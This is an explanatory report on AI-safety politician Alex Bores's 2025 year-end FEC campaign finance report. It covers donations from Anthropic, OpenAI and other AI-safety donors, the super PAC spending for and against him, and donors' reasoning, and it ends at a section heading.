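# Alex Bores's Year-End 2025 Campaign Finance Report and Its AI-Safety Donors

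## Who is Alex Bores, and what did his campaign have to disclose?

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, ran for the US House of Representatives in 2025 and 2026. He sought the seat Jerry Nadler was giving up in New York's 12th congressional district, which includes Midtown Manhattan and the Upper East and Upper West Sides. He finished second to Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblymember, in the primary on June 23, 2026 (WYSU, 2026). Candidates for Congress must report their campaign finances to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the reports. Bores's committee, Alex Bores for NY, filed its first report in January 2026, covering the last weeks of 2025. The report drew attention because a good part of the money came from donors who work in artificial intelligence or worry about its dangers.

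Bores was born in Manhattan in 1990 and has a master's degree in computer science. From 2014 to 2019 he worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts. He has said he left because Palantir renewed its contract with ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bloomberg News later reported conflicting accounts of his departure, which he disputed. He won his Upper East Side Assembly seat in 2022.

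His best-known bill is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The version both houses passed in June 2025 required the largest AI developers to write safety protocols for severe risks such as help with making bioweapons, according to its sponsors' summary in the New York State Senate's *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*. That version also banned them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to drop the ban and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Developers must still publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

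### The super PAC that singled him out

Leading the Future is a super PAC that launched in August 2025. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. According to the Washington news outlet NOTUS, its main donors that year included OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investors Joe Lonsdale (a co-founder of Palantir) and Ron Conway, and the AI search company Perplexity. It has two affiliated super PACs, Think Big for Democratic primaries and American Mission for Republican ones, and a nonprofit advocacy arm, Build American AI.

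The network announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million left, but Leading the Future disclosed raising $50.3 million in the report it filed on January 30, 2026. Nearly all of that came from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Brockman and Brockman's wife Anna, who gave $12.5 million each. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put the total at $50.8 million and the cash held by the super PAC and its affiliates at $49.6 million.

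The $125 million also covers the nonprofit side, which does not have to name its donors and, if it words its advertisements carefully, has to report only an annual total to the tax authorities. Some of the $125 million may be money that had been promised but not yet received, which outsiders can't check. The $50 million is the better number to compare with what Bores raised, because it too comes from itemized federal filings.

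In November 2025 the group named Bores as the first candidate it would try to defeat. Common Dreams, a progressive news site relaying a CNBC report, attributed the choice to his sponsorship of the RAISE Act. The group's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, said in NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* that its wider aim was to back politicians who would establish a "clear, consistent national framework" for AI and help the country win its race with China. Such a framework would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The industry had tried and failed twice in 2025 to get Congress to block state laws, so a state legislator with a successful AI bill who was now running for Congress would understandably be unwelcome.

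Bores (2026) described the motive more bluntly in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, published in The Nation. He asserted that the group's founders had said publicly that they wanted to "make an example" of him so that other politicians would leave AI alone. His account has some support, since Lasher co-sponsored the same act and, as WYSU noted, did not attract the same attacks. But Bores was the bill's lead sponsor in the Assembly and made AI central to his campaign, so the group could have picked him on policy grounds alone, with the warning to others as a side effect. The companies were also not fully aligned with the super PACs. OpenAI, whose president was helping to fund the campaign against Bores, expressed support for the signed act, as did its rival Anthropic.

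### Why the first report came in January

Bores filed the FEC's *Statement of Candidacy* (2025) on October 20, 2025, and designated Alex Bores for NY as his principal campaign committee. In a year without a federal election, House campaigns that file quarterly must file reports by April 15, July 15 and October 15, and a year-end report by January 31. Because Bores entered five days after the October deadline, his committee could raise money for more than three months before it had to disclose any donors. The FEC must make each report public within 48 hours of receiving it.

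A report can also change after that. If a donor's details turn out to be wrong, the committee files an amended report, which the FEC publishes while keeping the original on record. Two people who count the same donors a few weeks apart may get slightly different totals simply because the report was amended in between.

### What a donor's entry contains

The FEC sets out the basic rule in its guide *Individual contributions*. A campaign must itemize a gift, meaning list it separately, if the gift exceeds $200 or if it brings the donor's total for the election cycle above $200. The entry gives:

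- the donor's name, mailing address, employer and occupation
- the date and amount of the gift, and the election it is for
- the donor's running total for the cycle

Everyone below the threshold goes into one lump sum, unless the campaign chooses to list them anyway.

The share of money that comes from unnamed donors varies by campaign. Liam Elkind, who was raising money for the same House seat, filed his year-end *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) with the FEC on January 31. His committee took in $59,617 from individuals in the last three months of 2025. Of that, $34,832 was unitemized, so readers can match only about 42% of the money to named donors. The report lists one $50 gift under its donor's name because that donor's total had reached $225.

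Any count of donors from AI companies depends on the employers that donors report. The FEC's *Individual contributions to federal candidates and committees* (2020), an article for the public by Paul Stoetzer, explains that the law requires a campaign to ask for this information in writing and, if the donor leaves it out, to ask at least once more within 30 days. The campaign need not investigate. Several of Elkind's donors are listed as "Not Employed" and one as "Self". A researcher between jobs, or the spouse of someone at an AI laboratory, can look like any other donor. The form also has no line for why a person gave, so "AI-safety donor" is a label that outsiders apply afterwards, based on an employer's name or something the donor has said in public.

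Federal law bars corporations, including AI companies, from contributing to candidates and from using bonuses or other payments to reimburse employees who do. "Anthropic money" in a candidate's report can therefore only mean personal money from people who work at Anthropic.

### Gifts through ActBlue

Many Democratic candidates, including Bores, collect donations online through ActBlue, a payment platform that is also a registered political committee. One of his ActBlue donation pages, *Alex Bores*, listed his work to "promote AI safety" among the reasons to contribute. ActBlue is legally a conduit, which means that donors earmark their contributions for a candidate and ActBlue passes them on.

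An itemized $500 gift through ActBlue appears as two $500 entries in the campaign's report, one under the donor's name and one directly below it under ActBlue's. Only the first counts towards the total, so anyone who adds up every entry will count the money twice. The error would be large, because ActBlue handled all but $4,500 of what Elkind raised that quarter. The two entries can also have different dates. One of Elkind's donors gave on November 20, but the matching ActBlue entry is dated December 31.

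ActBlue has to disclose every earmarked gift in its own filings, whatever the amount. So a $25 donor whose gift the campaign reports only as part of a lump sum still appears in ActBlue's public filings.

### The $3,500 limit and the general election

An individual could give a candidate at most $3,500 per election in this cycle, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). The primary and the general election count separately, so a donor could give Bores $7,000 in the autumn of 2025, including $3,500 for a general election he might not reach.

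The campaign must account for that second half separately. If the candidate loses the primary, Commission regulations give the campaign 60 days to refund the money or get the donor's permission to put it to another lawful use. In a district as Democratic as this one, the primary is the contest that matters, and a $7,000 donor gave the campaign only $3,500 to spend on it. A fundraising total that includes many such gifts therefore overstates what the candidate could spend to win the nomination.

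### Hard money and the super PACs

Money that people give directly to a candidate under these limits is called hard money, and the campaign decides how to spend it. Super PACs follow different rules, and what they spent on this race, for or against Bores, doesn't count towards the fundraising total in his report.

Bores would have needed maximum primary contributions from about 3,570 people to match one of the $12.5 million gifts to Leading the Future.

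He did get super PACs of his own, though mostly after the year-end books had closed. In February 2026 Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that the other side had already spent $1.1 million on attacks and that a committee linked to Public First Action, a group that Anthropic helps to fund, was putting in $450,000 for Bores. By early June the picture had changed a good deal. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, kept by a publication that covers the politics of AI, had Think Big at $4.17 million against him and three super PACs at about $5.5 million for him:

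| Super PAC | Position on Bores | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Against | $4.17 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For | $3.01 million |
| You Can Push Back | For | $1.90 million |
| Dream NYC | For | $581,549 |

Jobs and Democracy PAC is the committee linked to Public First Action. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen launched You Can Push Back. Leading the Future's network also kept spending, and its total against Bores eventually passed $8 million.

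### Seventy-three days

The events that bear on the year-end report fall close together:

- **October 20, 2025:** Bores enters the race, and supporters concerned with AI safety begin urging others to donate.
- **November 16:** Bores gets a call, by his own account, telling him that Leading the Future has made him its main target and will spend "millions".
- **November 17:** The news is public. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of the large technology companies, congratulates him on it the same day.
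- **Early December:** The super PAC raises its figure to at least $10 million, again by Bores's account.
- **December 19:** Hochul signs the weakened RAISE Act.
- **December 31:** The books close.
- **January 31, 2026:** The year-end report falls due.

A year-end report nominally covers three months, but Bores's covered only 73 days. He raised $2.2 million in that time, according to City & State's *Only 12% of Alex Bores’ donations come from NY-12* (2026). He had been raising money for four weeks when the super PAC announced that it was targeting him, and a little over six weeks remained in the period. Every itemized gift is dated, so a reader can sort the larger donors into those who gave before the announcement and those who gave after it, a necessary first step in arguing that the attack itself brought in the money.

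## How much had the campaign raised by the end of 2025?

Alex Bores for NY took in $2,236,329 between October 20 and December 31, 2025, an average of about $30,600 a day. It spent $191,021 and ended the year with $2,045,308 in cash and no debts. These figures come from a table of House campaigns that the FEC (2026) generated on March 17. The data company Quiver Quantitative lists the same receipts and cash in *Fundraising in New York's 12th Congressional District*.

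Individuals gave 99.97% of the money, and Bores put in nothing of his own. The remaining $750 is listed in a column for PACs and other committees, including those of other politicians. In December, Bores said that he refused corporate PAC money and had so far taken nothing from any PAC, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *NY Assemblyman Alex Bores ’13, Architect of AI Regulation Bill, Mounts Run* (2025). The $750 doesn't necessarily contradict him, because it may have come from another politician's committee or arrived after he spoke.

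The FEC's table doesn't separate itemized gifts from the lump sum of small ones. In Micah Lasher's year-end report, small gifts made up $27,581 of $669,450, or 4%. The split in Bores's report limits how much of the money readers can trace to named people and their employers.

### The first day

Erik Bottcher, a city councilmember running for the same seat, raised $683,241 within 24 hours of filing his paperwork. Metro Weekly described this as the largest first-day total ever for a single candidate in New York.

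Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, urged readers concerned about AI safety to give on October 20, the day the campaign launched. Campaigns often announce what they raised on their first day, and a large figure helps a candidate win endorsements. Neyman estimated that a dollar given on launch day was worth 2.5 times as much to Bores as a dollar given in 2026, and that a dollar given later in 2025 was worth twice as much as one given in 2026. He based these rough multipliers on conversations with political operatives, and used the low end of their range because operatives have an interest in making donations sound urgent. He guessed that Bores would pass Bottcher's total but did not consider it certain.

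The summary pages of an FEC report don't break down fundraising by day, so the $2.2 million total doesn't show whether Bores passed Bottcher's one-day total. To match it, Bores would have had to raise 31% of his year-end total in one day, leaving an average of about $21,600 for each of the other 72 days. Finding the actual share requires adding up the gifts dated October 20, using ActBlue's own filings for the small ones that the campaign didn't itemize.

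Knowing how much Bores raised on launch day would help in judging the super PAC's effect on his fundraising, since the attack can't have prompted that money. The more he raised that day, the less of the quarter's total could be due to the attack.

Despite the record, Bottcher had left the race by the end of December to run in a special election for a State Senate seat, which he won in February, as City & State reported.

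Donors who wanted to make Bores look strong also had a reason to give by December 31. The campaign's next quarterly report was not due until April, so a gift made on January 1 would have stayed out of public view for more than three months. Because the period included both the launch and this deadline, $30,600 a day is a poor guide to what the campaign could expect to raise in an ordinary week.

### Bores and his rivals

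City & State counted 12 Democrats running, one of whom, George Conway, had not yet reported any contributions. Bores had raised the most, but the size of his lead depends on the period measured, because some of his rivals had started months earlier. The table shows Quiver Quantitative's figures for the last quarter and the FEC's for the whole year.

| Candidate | October to December | All of 2025 | Own money, all of 2025 | Cash on December 31 |
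|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | $2,236,329 | $2,236,329 | $0 | $2,045,308 |
| Micah Lasher | $672,450 | $1,374,760 | $0 | $1,175,304 |
| Alan Pardee | $484,691 | $1,142,890 | $700,000 | $988,859 |
| Jack Schlossberg | $1,117,588 | $1,117,588 | $0 | $605,947 |
| Liam Elkind | $59,617 | $610,472 | $0 | $395,978 |

In the fourth quarter, Bores raised 3.3 times as much as Lasher, who went on to win the primary. Over the full year he raised 1.6 times as much, because Lasher had raised about $702,000 before October. The yearly ratio is more useful for judging who could afford a campaign, and the quarterly ratio for comparing how fast each man was raising money once both were in the race. The quarterly comparison favors Bores, though, because his quarter included his launch.

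Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, is a fairer comparison on timing because he also raised all of his money for the year in the last quarter. Bores raised almost exactly twice as much. By December 31, Schlossberg had spent 46% of his money and Bores had spent 9%, which left Bores with more than three times as much cash.

Pardee, an investor, ranks third in total receipts only because he put in $700,000 of his own money, 61% of his total. He raised $442,889 from other people, less than Elkind did. Quiver Quantitative's page lists Pardee's $484,691 for the quarter as coming entirely from individuals. That is more than he raised from other people in the whole year, according to the FEC, so Quiver's "individual" share must include some of his own money. Bores's figures don't have this problem because he gave his campaign nothing.

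Elkind's figures show how quickly a good start can fade. He raised 90% of his 2025 money before October.

### What a $7,000 gift was worth

The $2.2 million total includes money for both the primary and the general election, so a $7,000 gift, half for each, counted in full on the day it arrived.

A donor who followed Neyman's advice and gave $7,000 through ActBlue on October 20 would have added $7,000 to the campaign's reported receipts. ActBlue charges a fee that Neyman put at 4%, or $280, which leaves $6,720. Bores can spend half of that, $3,360, against Lasher in the primary. The campaign has to keep the other half for a general election campaign.

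Donors could avoid the fee by using a bank transfer, and Neyman suggested that people giving after launch day consider it. On launch day he preferred ActBlue because its donations arrived immediately, while a check or wire might have missed the first-day count. Campaigns normally report a gift at its full value and record the fee as spending. If every donor had used ActBlue, fees at that rate would have come to about $89,000, nearly half of what the campaign spent in 2025.

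Bores lost the primary, so the campaign could not use the second $3,500 for its original purpose. It had 60 days, until around August 22, 2026, to refund or redirect the money. A commenter on *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* had asked whether the refund would be automatic. Another suggested setting a reminder for September 2026 and contacting the campaign if the refund had not arrived.

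Neyman thought the second $3,500 was a better bargain for donors than the first, even though Bores would probably never get to spend it. He gave Bores a 20% chance of winning the primary, so he expected donors to get that money back four times out of five, for an average cost of 20 cents per dollar. He also thought that 50 to 60% of an early donation's value came from making the candidate look strong, which the second $3,500 does as well as the first. Half the value for a fifth of the cost makes the second $3,500 about 2.5 times as good a bargain. Even if only 30% of the value came from making the candidate look strong, it would still be 1.5 times as good.

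This is reasonable advice for a donor, but it means the people most eager to help Bores had a good reason to give in the form that most inflates the report's headline total. That total is the figure that circulated. When Bores released his AI platform in February 2026, Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) gave the campaign's total as $2.2 million.

The report doesn't show how much of the $2.2 million was for the primary, because the FEC's form marks each itemized gift as primary or general but doesn't total them separately. A gift made before the primary normally counts towards the primary until the donor reaches $3,500, so general-election money can hardly have exceeded half the total, or $1.12 million. If all of the $191,021 the campaign spent went towards the primary, it had between $927,000 and $2.05 million left for that contest.

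The bottom of that range would require about 320 people who each gave $7,000 and no other donors, so the true figure was higher. The exact amount matters because it affects how many voters the campaign could win over with advertising. Neyman guessed that each additional voter would take about $300 of advertising, in a primary he expected to draw about 90,000 votes. He had no good source for the $300 and said it could be off by a factor of two. If it was about right, the difference between the top and bottom of the range would pay for enough advertising to win about 3,700 votes, or 4% of the turnout he expected.

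Lasher's cash surely includes some general-election money too. Even if all of his $1,175,304 was for the primary, Bores would have had less for the primary only if at least $870,000 of his own cash was for the general election. In that case, at least 78% of everything Bores raised would have come from people who gave more than $3,500. That is possible, given how hard his supporters were pushing $7,000 gifts, but the share would have to be even higher once Lasher's general-election money is excluded. Bores probably did start the year with more to spend on the primary, though by less than the $870,000 gap in their bank balances suggests.

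### What the other side had spent

By December 31, very little of the super PAC's money had gone into the race. An affiliate of Leading the Future spent $118,000 against Bores in 2025, according to LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people and organisations. Bores had raised about 19 times that amount.

The group had reportedly pledged $10 million, more than four times Bores's total, but had spent about 1% of it by the end of the year. So the donors who responded to the attack in November and December were mostly responding to an announcement. The campaign continued to describe the pledge as if the money were already being spent. "The worst people in America are spending $10 million against Alex," Bores's spokesperson Alyssa Cass told City & State early in 2026. According to LittleSis, the affiliate spent a further $1.3 million in the first part of that year, which would bring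 the total to about $1.4 million.

Cass was wrong about the timing of the spending but not far off on the amount. Newsday reported that the subsidiary had spent $7.6 million against Bores by June, and the final figure was about $8 million. That was about $2 million less than pledged, but more than three times what Bores had raised by the end of 2025.

It was also far more than his early supporters had expected. Neyman wrote in October that the super PAC had an 80% chance of getting involved even if Bores raised very little, and that an extra $1 million on launch day would raise that chance by five percentage points. He took about 10% off the value of a donation to allow for the risk of provoking the group. If it did get involved, he expected it to spend perhaps $2 million, based on what Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, had spent on congressional races in 2024, but it ended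 up spending roughly four times his estimate.

He hadn't allowed for similar spending on Bores's behalf either. Fortune (2026) put the final spending by super PACs that favoured AI safety at $19 million in support of Bores. Adding the $8 million spent against him brings the total to $27 million, about 12 times what his own campaign had reported raising by the end of 2025.

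## How much came from Anthropic employees and other AI-safety donors, and why did they give?

On October 20, the day Bores launched his campaign, Eric Neyman asked people worried about AI to give Bores the full $7,000. Neyman had written about political donations for several years, and many of his readers belong to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to put money and work where they will do the most good. Many of them think advanced AI could kill everyone, and some work at the companies building it.

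He asked readers to give through his link rather than the campaign's website. The link opened a separate ActBlue page and carried a tag for the forum where he posted, so the campaign could tell that these donors cared about AI safety. The tag doesn't appear in the FEC's records.

### What $7,000 would buy

Neyman estimated that every $85,000 donated on launch day would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. A $7,000 gift would therefore add about 0.08 points.

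Extra money changes the result only if the candidate would otherwise lose narrowly, so Neyman began by estimating the chance of that. As a rough model, he assumed the winning margin was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 30 percentage points, which gives a 1 in 30 chance of a margin under one point. He gave Bores a two-thirds chance of being in the top two in such a race, and a one-half chance of then losing. That comes to 1 in 90, or 1.1%. A more careful simulation gave 1.45%, which he raised to 1.6% for a loss by fewer than 1,000 votes.

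He guessed that each vote would take $300 in advertising, so 1,000 votes would cost $300,000. That would buy a 1.6% chance of changing the winner, or about $190,000 per percentage point. He divided this by 2.5, his multiplier for launch-day money, which lowered the cost to $75,000, then raised it to about $85,000 to allow for provoking the super PAC. His estimate for money given later in 2025 was $105,000 per percentage point.

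Jack Schlossberg joined the race after the launch despite the large early fundraising total. The multiplier was based partly on the idea that such a total would keep rivals out.

Michael Dickens, who also writes about where to donate, later rebuilt the model and found its structure reasonable. His main criticism was that Neyman had used single numbers for quantities that nobody knows well. Dickens replaced most of them with ranges and estimated a 50% chance that a percentage point would cost between $36,000 and $380,000 for money given after launch day but still in 2025. He estimated that Neyman's own range for that period would have been $49,000 to $210,000, which has about the same middle but a much lower top.

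Most of the uncertainty comes from the cost of winning a vote. Dickens spent 15 minutes looking for research on it and thought $300 sounded about right, but used a tenfold range. He suspected that Neyman's 10% allowance for provoking the super PAC was too low, but kept it because he had no evidence for a better number. He also wrongly believed that super PACs can't advertise directly for or against particular candidates. Think Big later did so for months.

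### Why a long shot seemed worth it

At $85,000 per percentage point, a certain win would cost $8.5 million if the price stayed constant, which Neyman didn't expect. He thought the same money could instead start about ten people on careers in AI policy, and that those careers would probably be worth much less than having Bores in Congress.

Neyman argued that Bores might be the only member of Congress to make AI safety his top priority, and that a single representative can sometimes direct a small part of a very large budget. He also estimated that Bores, if elected, would have a 4% chance of later becoming a senator and the same chance of holding a cabinet-level post. He argued that a win would also show other legislators that they could sponsor AI bills and still win elections despite the industry's spending.

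He then put a number on the whole thing. He thought wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government could change the probability of an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, by about 5 percentage points. Congress accounts for perhaps 10% of what the government does, and Bores might make Congress 2% better on AI. Neyman doubled the result because Bores might do as much good outside Congress as in it:

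5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000

If that is right, a $7,000 gift on launch day reduces the risk by about one in six million. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, that reduction is equivalent to saving about 1,300 lives.

Nobody can check this figure, because each input is a guess. If Neyman overestimated Bores's effect on Congress tenfold, the estimate falls from 1,300 lives to 130. Even that would be an extraordinary bargain for $7,000, which largely explains why people would give the maximum to a candidate they expected to lose.

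Someone can fear AI as much as Neyman does and still reject the argument. One reader pointed out that Bores had called safety the pro-innovation position and had praised New York's spending on AI research. That reader thought humanity's best hope was to ban development of the most advanced AI until someone worked out how to make it safe. A congressman committed to innovation might resist a ban more firmly than an ordinary Democrat with no strong views on AI. If so, Bores could help pass moderate rules and still be the wrong candidate for people who want a ban. Neyman's donors were betting that moderate rules were worth having.

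### The price of a public donation

A donation to a Democrat stays on record permanently, and Neyman's best guess was that the Trump administration was illegally holding such donations against some job applicants. He estimated a 50% chance that a current or future administration would do this. If one did, he thought the donation would keep a technical researcher from getting a government job 20% of the time and a policy researcher 40% of the time.

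Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely the donor is to want such a job and how much good they would do in it. Neyman guessed that a typical technical researcher has a 5 to 10% chance of wanting the job and would do 1 to 3% as much good in it as electing Bores would. Multiplying these gives at most 0.3%, and he thought a $7,000 gift made sense for technical researchers if the result was no more than 2%. He considered it a close call for policy researchers, because their cutoff was 1% and they are much more likely to want a government job.

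He advised most people in the field not to make small donations if they had no recent record of giving to Democrats. A $250 donation does 1/28 as much good as a $7,000 donation but still puts the donor's name in the database.

Another reader thought all this was far too cautious, since hardly anyone looks up a stranger's donations. Someone else replied that people working in government had confirmed the administration was checking.

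### Counting the gifts

Politico counted $168,500 in direct gifts to Bores from Anthropic employees, $57,000 from OpenAI employees and $58,000 from employees of Google and its AI lab DeepMind, according to a summary by AI Directory, a website that lists AI tools. If all of this money arrived in 2025, Anthropic employees gave about 7.5% of the $2.2 million Bores reported, and employees of the three companies together gave about 13%.

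The summary doesn't give the dates Politico's count covers, so some of the money could have arrived in 2026. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counts donations through the end of March 2026. Its figures include whatever these employees had given by December, so they give a rough upper limit on the year-end share.

| Employer | Politico's count | Share of the year-end total | Transformer's count to March 2026 | Highest possible year-end share |
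|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $168,500 | 7.5% | $186,000 | 8.3% |
| OpenAI | $57,000 | 2.5% | $57,500 | 2.6% |
| Google | $58,000 | 2.6% | $73,800 | 3.3% |
| Microsoft | – | – | $23,000 | 1.0% |
| Meta | – | – | $16,250 | 0.7% |

The two counts of OpenAI money differ by $500, and the two counts of Anthropic money by $17,500. These gaps would make sense if Politico used the year-end report and a few more Anthropic employees gave over the winter, but the two outlets may instead have matched employers differently. Either way, the Anthropic share can't have been much above 8%, and all five companies together account for no more than 16%.

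In a narrower count, the San Francisco Standard reportedly found that 20 Anthropic employees and 8 OpenAI employees gave about $173,000 on a single day in October. They averaged nearly $6,200 each, so most of the 28 must have given the full $7,000. The day was presumably October 20, in which case the group supplied about a quarter of what Bores needed to match Erik Bottcher's first-day record. By Neyman's estimate, their money raised Bores's chance of winning by about two percentage points.

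### What employees gave later

The totals kept growing in 2026, but the year-end share excludes donations made after 2025. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, counted $254,000 given by 45 Anthropic employees and $86,000 given by 16 OpenAI employees between January 2025 and June 2026. A later version of Transformer's tracker lists $263,000 from Anthropic employees.

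That $263,000 came from 47 people. Thirty gave $7,000 each, fourteen gave $3,500 each, and three gave less. At least $105,000 of the money was therefore for a general election that Bores never reached, which left him at most $158,000 to spend on the primary.

None of the 47 listed an occupation in public policy, though the same tracker lists a dozen of Anthropic's policy staff as donors to AnthroPAC, an employee-funded committee that will probably support candidates of both parties. Neyman's advice would produce a similar pattern, with technical staff giving Bores the maximum and policy staff giving him nothing, but this doesn't prove that anyone followed it. Well-paid engineers can afford to give $7,000 without weighing the costs and benefits, and people who lobby both parties for a living have their own reasons to avoid backing a Democrat in public.

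### What an employer's name can't tell us

Company totals are a rough measure of donations motivated by AI safety, because they count all employee donations, whatever the reason, and leave out donors who care about AI safety but work elsewhere.

The evidence that donors gave because of AI safety is weakest for Google employees. Google has a large office in Manhattan, and some of its employees presumably gave to Bores because he was running in their district. Google employees gave an average of $2,460, compared with $3,321 for Anthropic employees. A Google engineer who gave because of his housing record would count towards the 13% just as much as a DeepMind safety researcher.

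On the other side are the nonprofits. Bores and Scott Wiener, a California state senator running for Congress in San Francisco, both received direct gifts from employees of four organisations close to effective altruism, as Transformer found:

- Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work
- Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control
- 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice
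- the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety

Transformer gives no totals for these groups. It discloses that its main donor is Coefficient Giving, but anyone can check Transformer's company counts against the FEC's records.

Supplying half of the $2.2 million would have taken about 160 AI-safety donors giving $7,000 each. The $283,500 that Politico counted equals about 40 such gifts, and some of those donors surely had other reasons for giving. The other 120 or so would have had to come from nonprofits, universities, other companies and people who listed no employer. That is conceivable, given how widely Neyman's readers are spread, but counts by company can't confirm it.

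Errors in the entries matter less. The filings Transformer examined listed one person as an OpenAI employee on $17,500 of campaign gifts, although that person had left for Anthropic in 2024. If $7,000 of that had gone to Bores, correcting the error would move about 0.3% of his year-end total from OpenAI to Anthropic without changing the combined figure. Unlisted gifts below the $200 threshold probably don't change the company totals much either, because Anthropic employees typically give $3,500 to a campaign.

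Only US citizens and permanent residents may legally donate, so the count also leaves out any Anthropic researchers who support the RAISE Act but are on work visas.

### Employees and their companies

Asked about the donations, Anthropic told Transformer that its employees give "as private citizens" and that the company had long publicly supported thoughtful AI policy. OpenAI referred Mission Local to its general statement that employees who take part in politics "speak for themselves and not OpenAI".

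Anthropic and its employees were on the same side, so a sceptic could suspect that staff were backing a candidate who suited their employer. The OpenAI gifts count against that explanation, because OpenAI employees gave to Bores while their company's president was funding the campaign against him. Many of the largest OpenAI donors to political campaigns also appear to work on safety.

By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had given more than $880,000 to political campaigns and committees. Bores and Wiener received the most, about a third of the total between them. They were running on opposite coasts, and their most obvious connection was AI legislation, since Wiener led the effort to pass SB 53, California's counterpart to Bores's RAISE Act. Concern about AI explains that pattern much better than local loyalty does. Individual donors' motives can't be inferred from it, though, and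 an employee may well care about AI safety and also own shares in a company that benefits from being seen as more careful than its competitors.

### Before the attack

If the San Francisco Standard's figure is right, about 71% of the money Anthropic and OpenAI employees gave Bores through March 2026, by Transformer's count, came on a single day in October. That was weeks before Leading the Future named him as its target, so at most about $70,000 of their money over that period could have been a response to the attack.

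But these donors did have the super PAC in mind. Neyman had warned them to expect it, and one of his reasons for giving was that Bores might beat it. Bores probably raised more money because donors expected the super PAC to oppose him, even before anyone had announced that it would.

The attack may have mattered more to later donations. Between the end of March and the later version of the tracker, the total from Anthropic employees rose 41%, from $186,000 to $263,000. By then the super PAC's advertisements were running, and donors could see that Bores had well-funded opponents without relying on Neyman's forecast.

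## How did the press and Bores's opponents read the donations?

In February 2026 City & State sorted the donations by address and found that only 12% of Bores's money came from the district he was running in. Applying its percentages to the $2,236,329 he reported gives these amounts:

| Where the donors lived | Share | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| The 12th district | 12% | $268,000 |
| Manhattan, including the district | 16% | $358,000 |
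| New York City | 22% | $492,000 |
| New York State | about 25% | $560,000 |
| Berkeley, California | 17% | $380,000 |
| California, including Berkeley | almost half | up to $1.1 million |

Donations came to roughly $3.10 per resident in Berkeley, which has about 122,000 people, and 21 cents in Manhattan, which has about 1.7 million. But just 55 people giving the full $7,000 each could account for Berkeley's total.

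City & State attributed the pattern to Bores's background in technology and to West Coast networks such as effective altruism. The employer counts fit that explanation but cover only part of the money. Employees of the five big AI companies gave at most about $357,000, so roughly $700,000 must have come from Californians who worked elsewhere or listed no employer. Some of them surely worked at AI safety nonprofits, but it's impossible to tell how many from addresses alone.

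The local share is low partly because he raised so much elsewhere. Without the California money, Manhattan's share rises to about 30%, still below Jack Schlossberg's 41% and far below Micah Lasher's 68%.

### The argument over local support

Lasher's campaign manager, Caroline Crowell, told City & State, "We're gonna get crushed in those Berkeley election districts." Bores's spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, answered that Bores was "raising money from ordinary Americans wherever he can get it" to fight the super PAC. She added that, of the candidates still in the race, he had raised the second-highest amount from Manhattan and the district, and in less time.

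The published shares are evidence against her claim about Manhattan. They work out to about $935,000 for Lasher, $458,000 for Schlossberg and $358,000 for Bores, which puts Bores third, about $100,000 behind Schlossberg.

Cass may have meant only the district, for which City & State gave no figures for Bores's rivals. Schlossberg would have finished behind Bores there only if less than 59% of his Manhattan money came from inside the district. Bores's own share was 75%, so second place for Bores looks doubtful, though possible.

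Small gifts could also change the order of Schlossberg and Bores. A campaign's report gives no address for donors it doesn't itemize. If City & State calculated Schlossberg's 41% from itemized gifts only, applying it to his full total overstates the amount traceable to Manhattan. He would drop below Bores if about 22% of his money had come in small gifts, a modest share for a candidate with a large social media following.

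The "less time" part is true of Lasher but not of Schlossberg, who entered the race after Bores did.

City & State's assessment of Bores was more favorable than its percentages suggest. It described the $260,000 or more he raised in the district as in line with his top competitors. That would be true of Lasher only if less than a third of his Manhattan money came from the district, which includes Midtown and the Upper East and Upper West Sides.

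### What the national press wrote about

National reporters seem to have been more interested in the people trying to beat Bores than in his donors. In April, Eric Neyman, whose October appeal had brought in many of the early donors, posted *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*. He wrote that the most common kind of story explained why AI billionaires were spending millions to stop Bores, citing the New York Times and Wired. He called the coverage positive, though he may have been generous because he wanted Bores to win. He thought the attacks had helped Bores, and he had raised his estimate of Bores's chances from 20% to 30%, in line with prediction markets.

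Neyman thought Bores was still likely to lose, and that Leading the Future could then take credit for the defeat and frighten other legislators, whether or not its advertisements had changed any votes. He therefore didn't conclude that the group had blundered. His contacts in Washington told him the intimidation was already working.

Politico, which had counted the gifts from AI company employees, also published criticism of the AI safety movement from the left. A commenter on Neyman's update quoted a Politico article in which Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, accused established AI safety groups of "coziness around AI development" and of spending heavily against people who wanted a pause. According to the commenter, Shakir also said in the article that he liked Bores.

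### The claim that Anthropic had bought him

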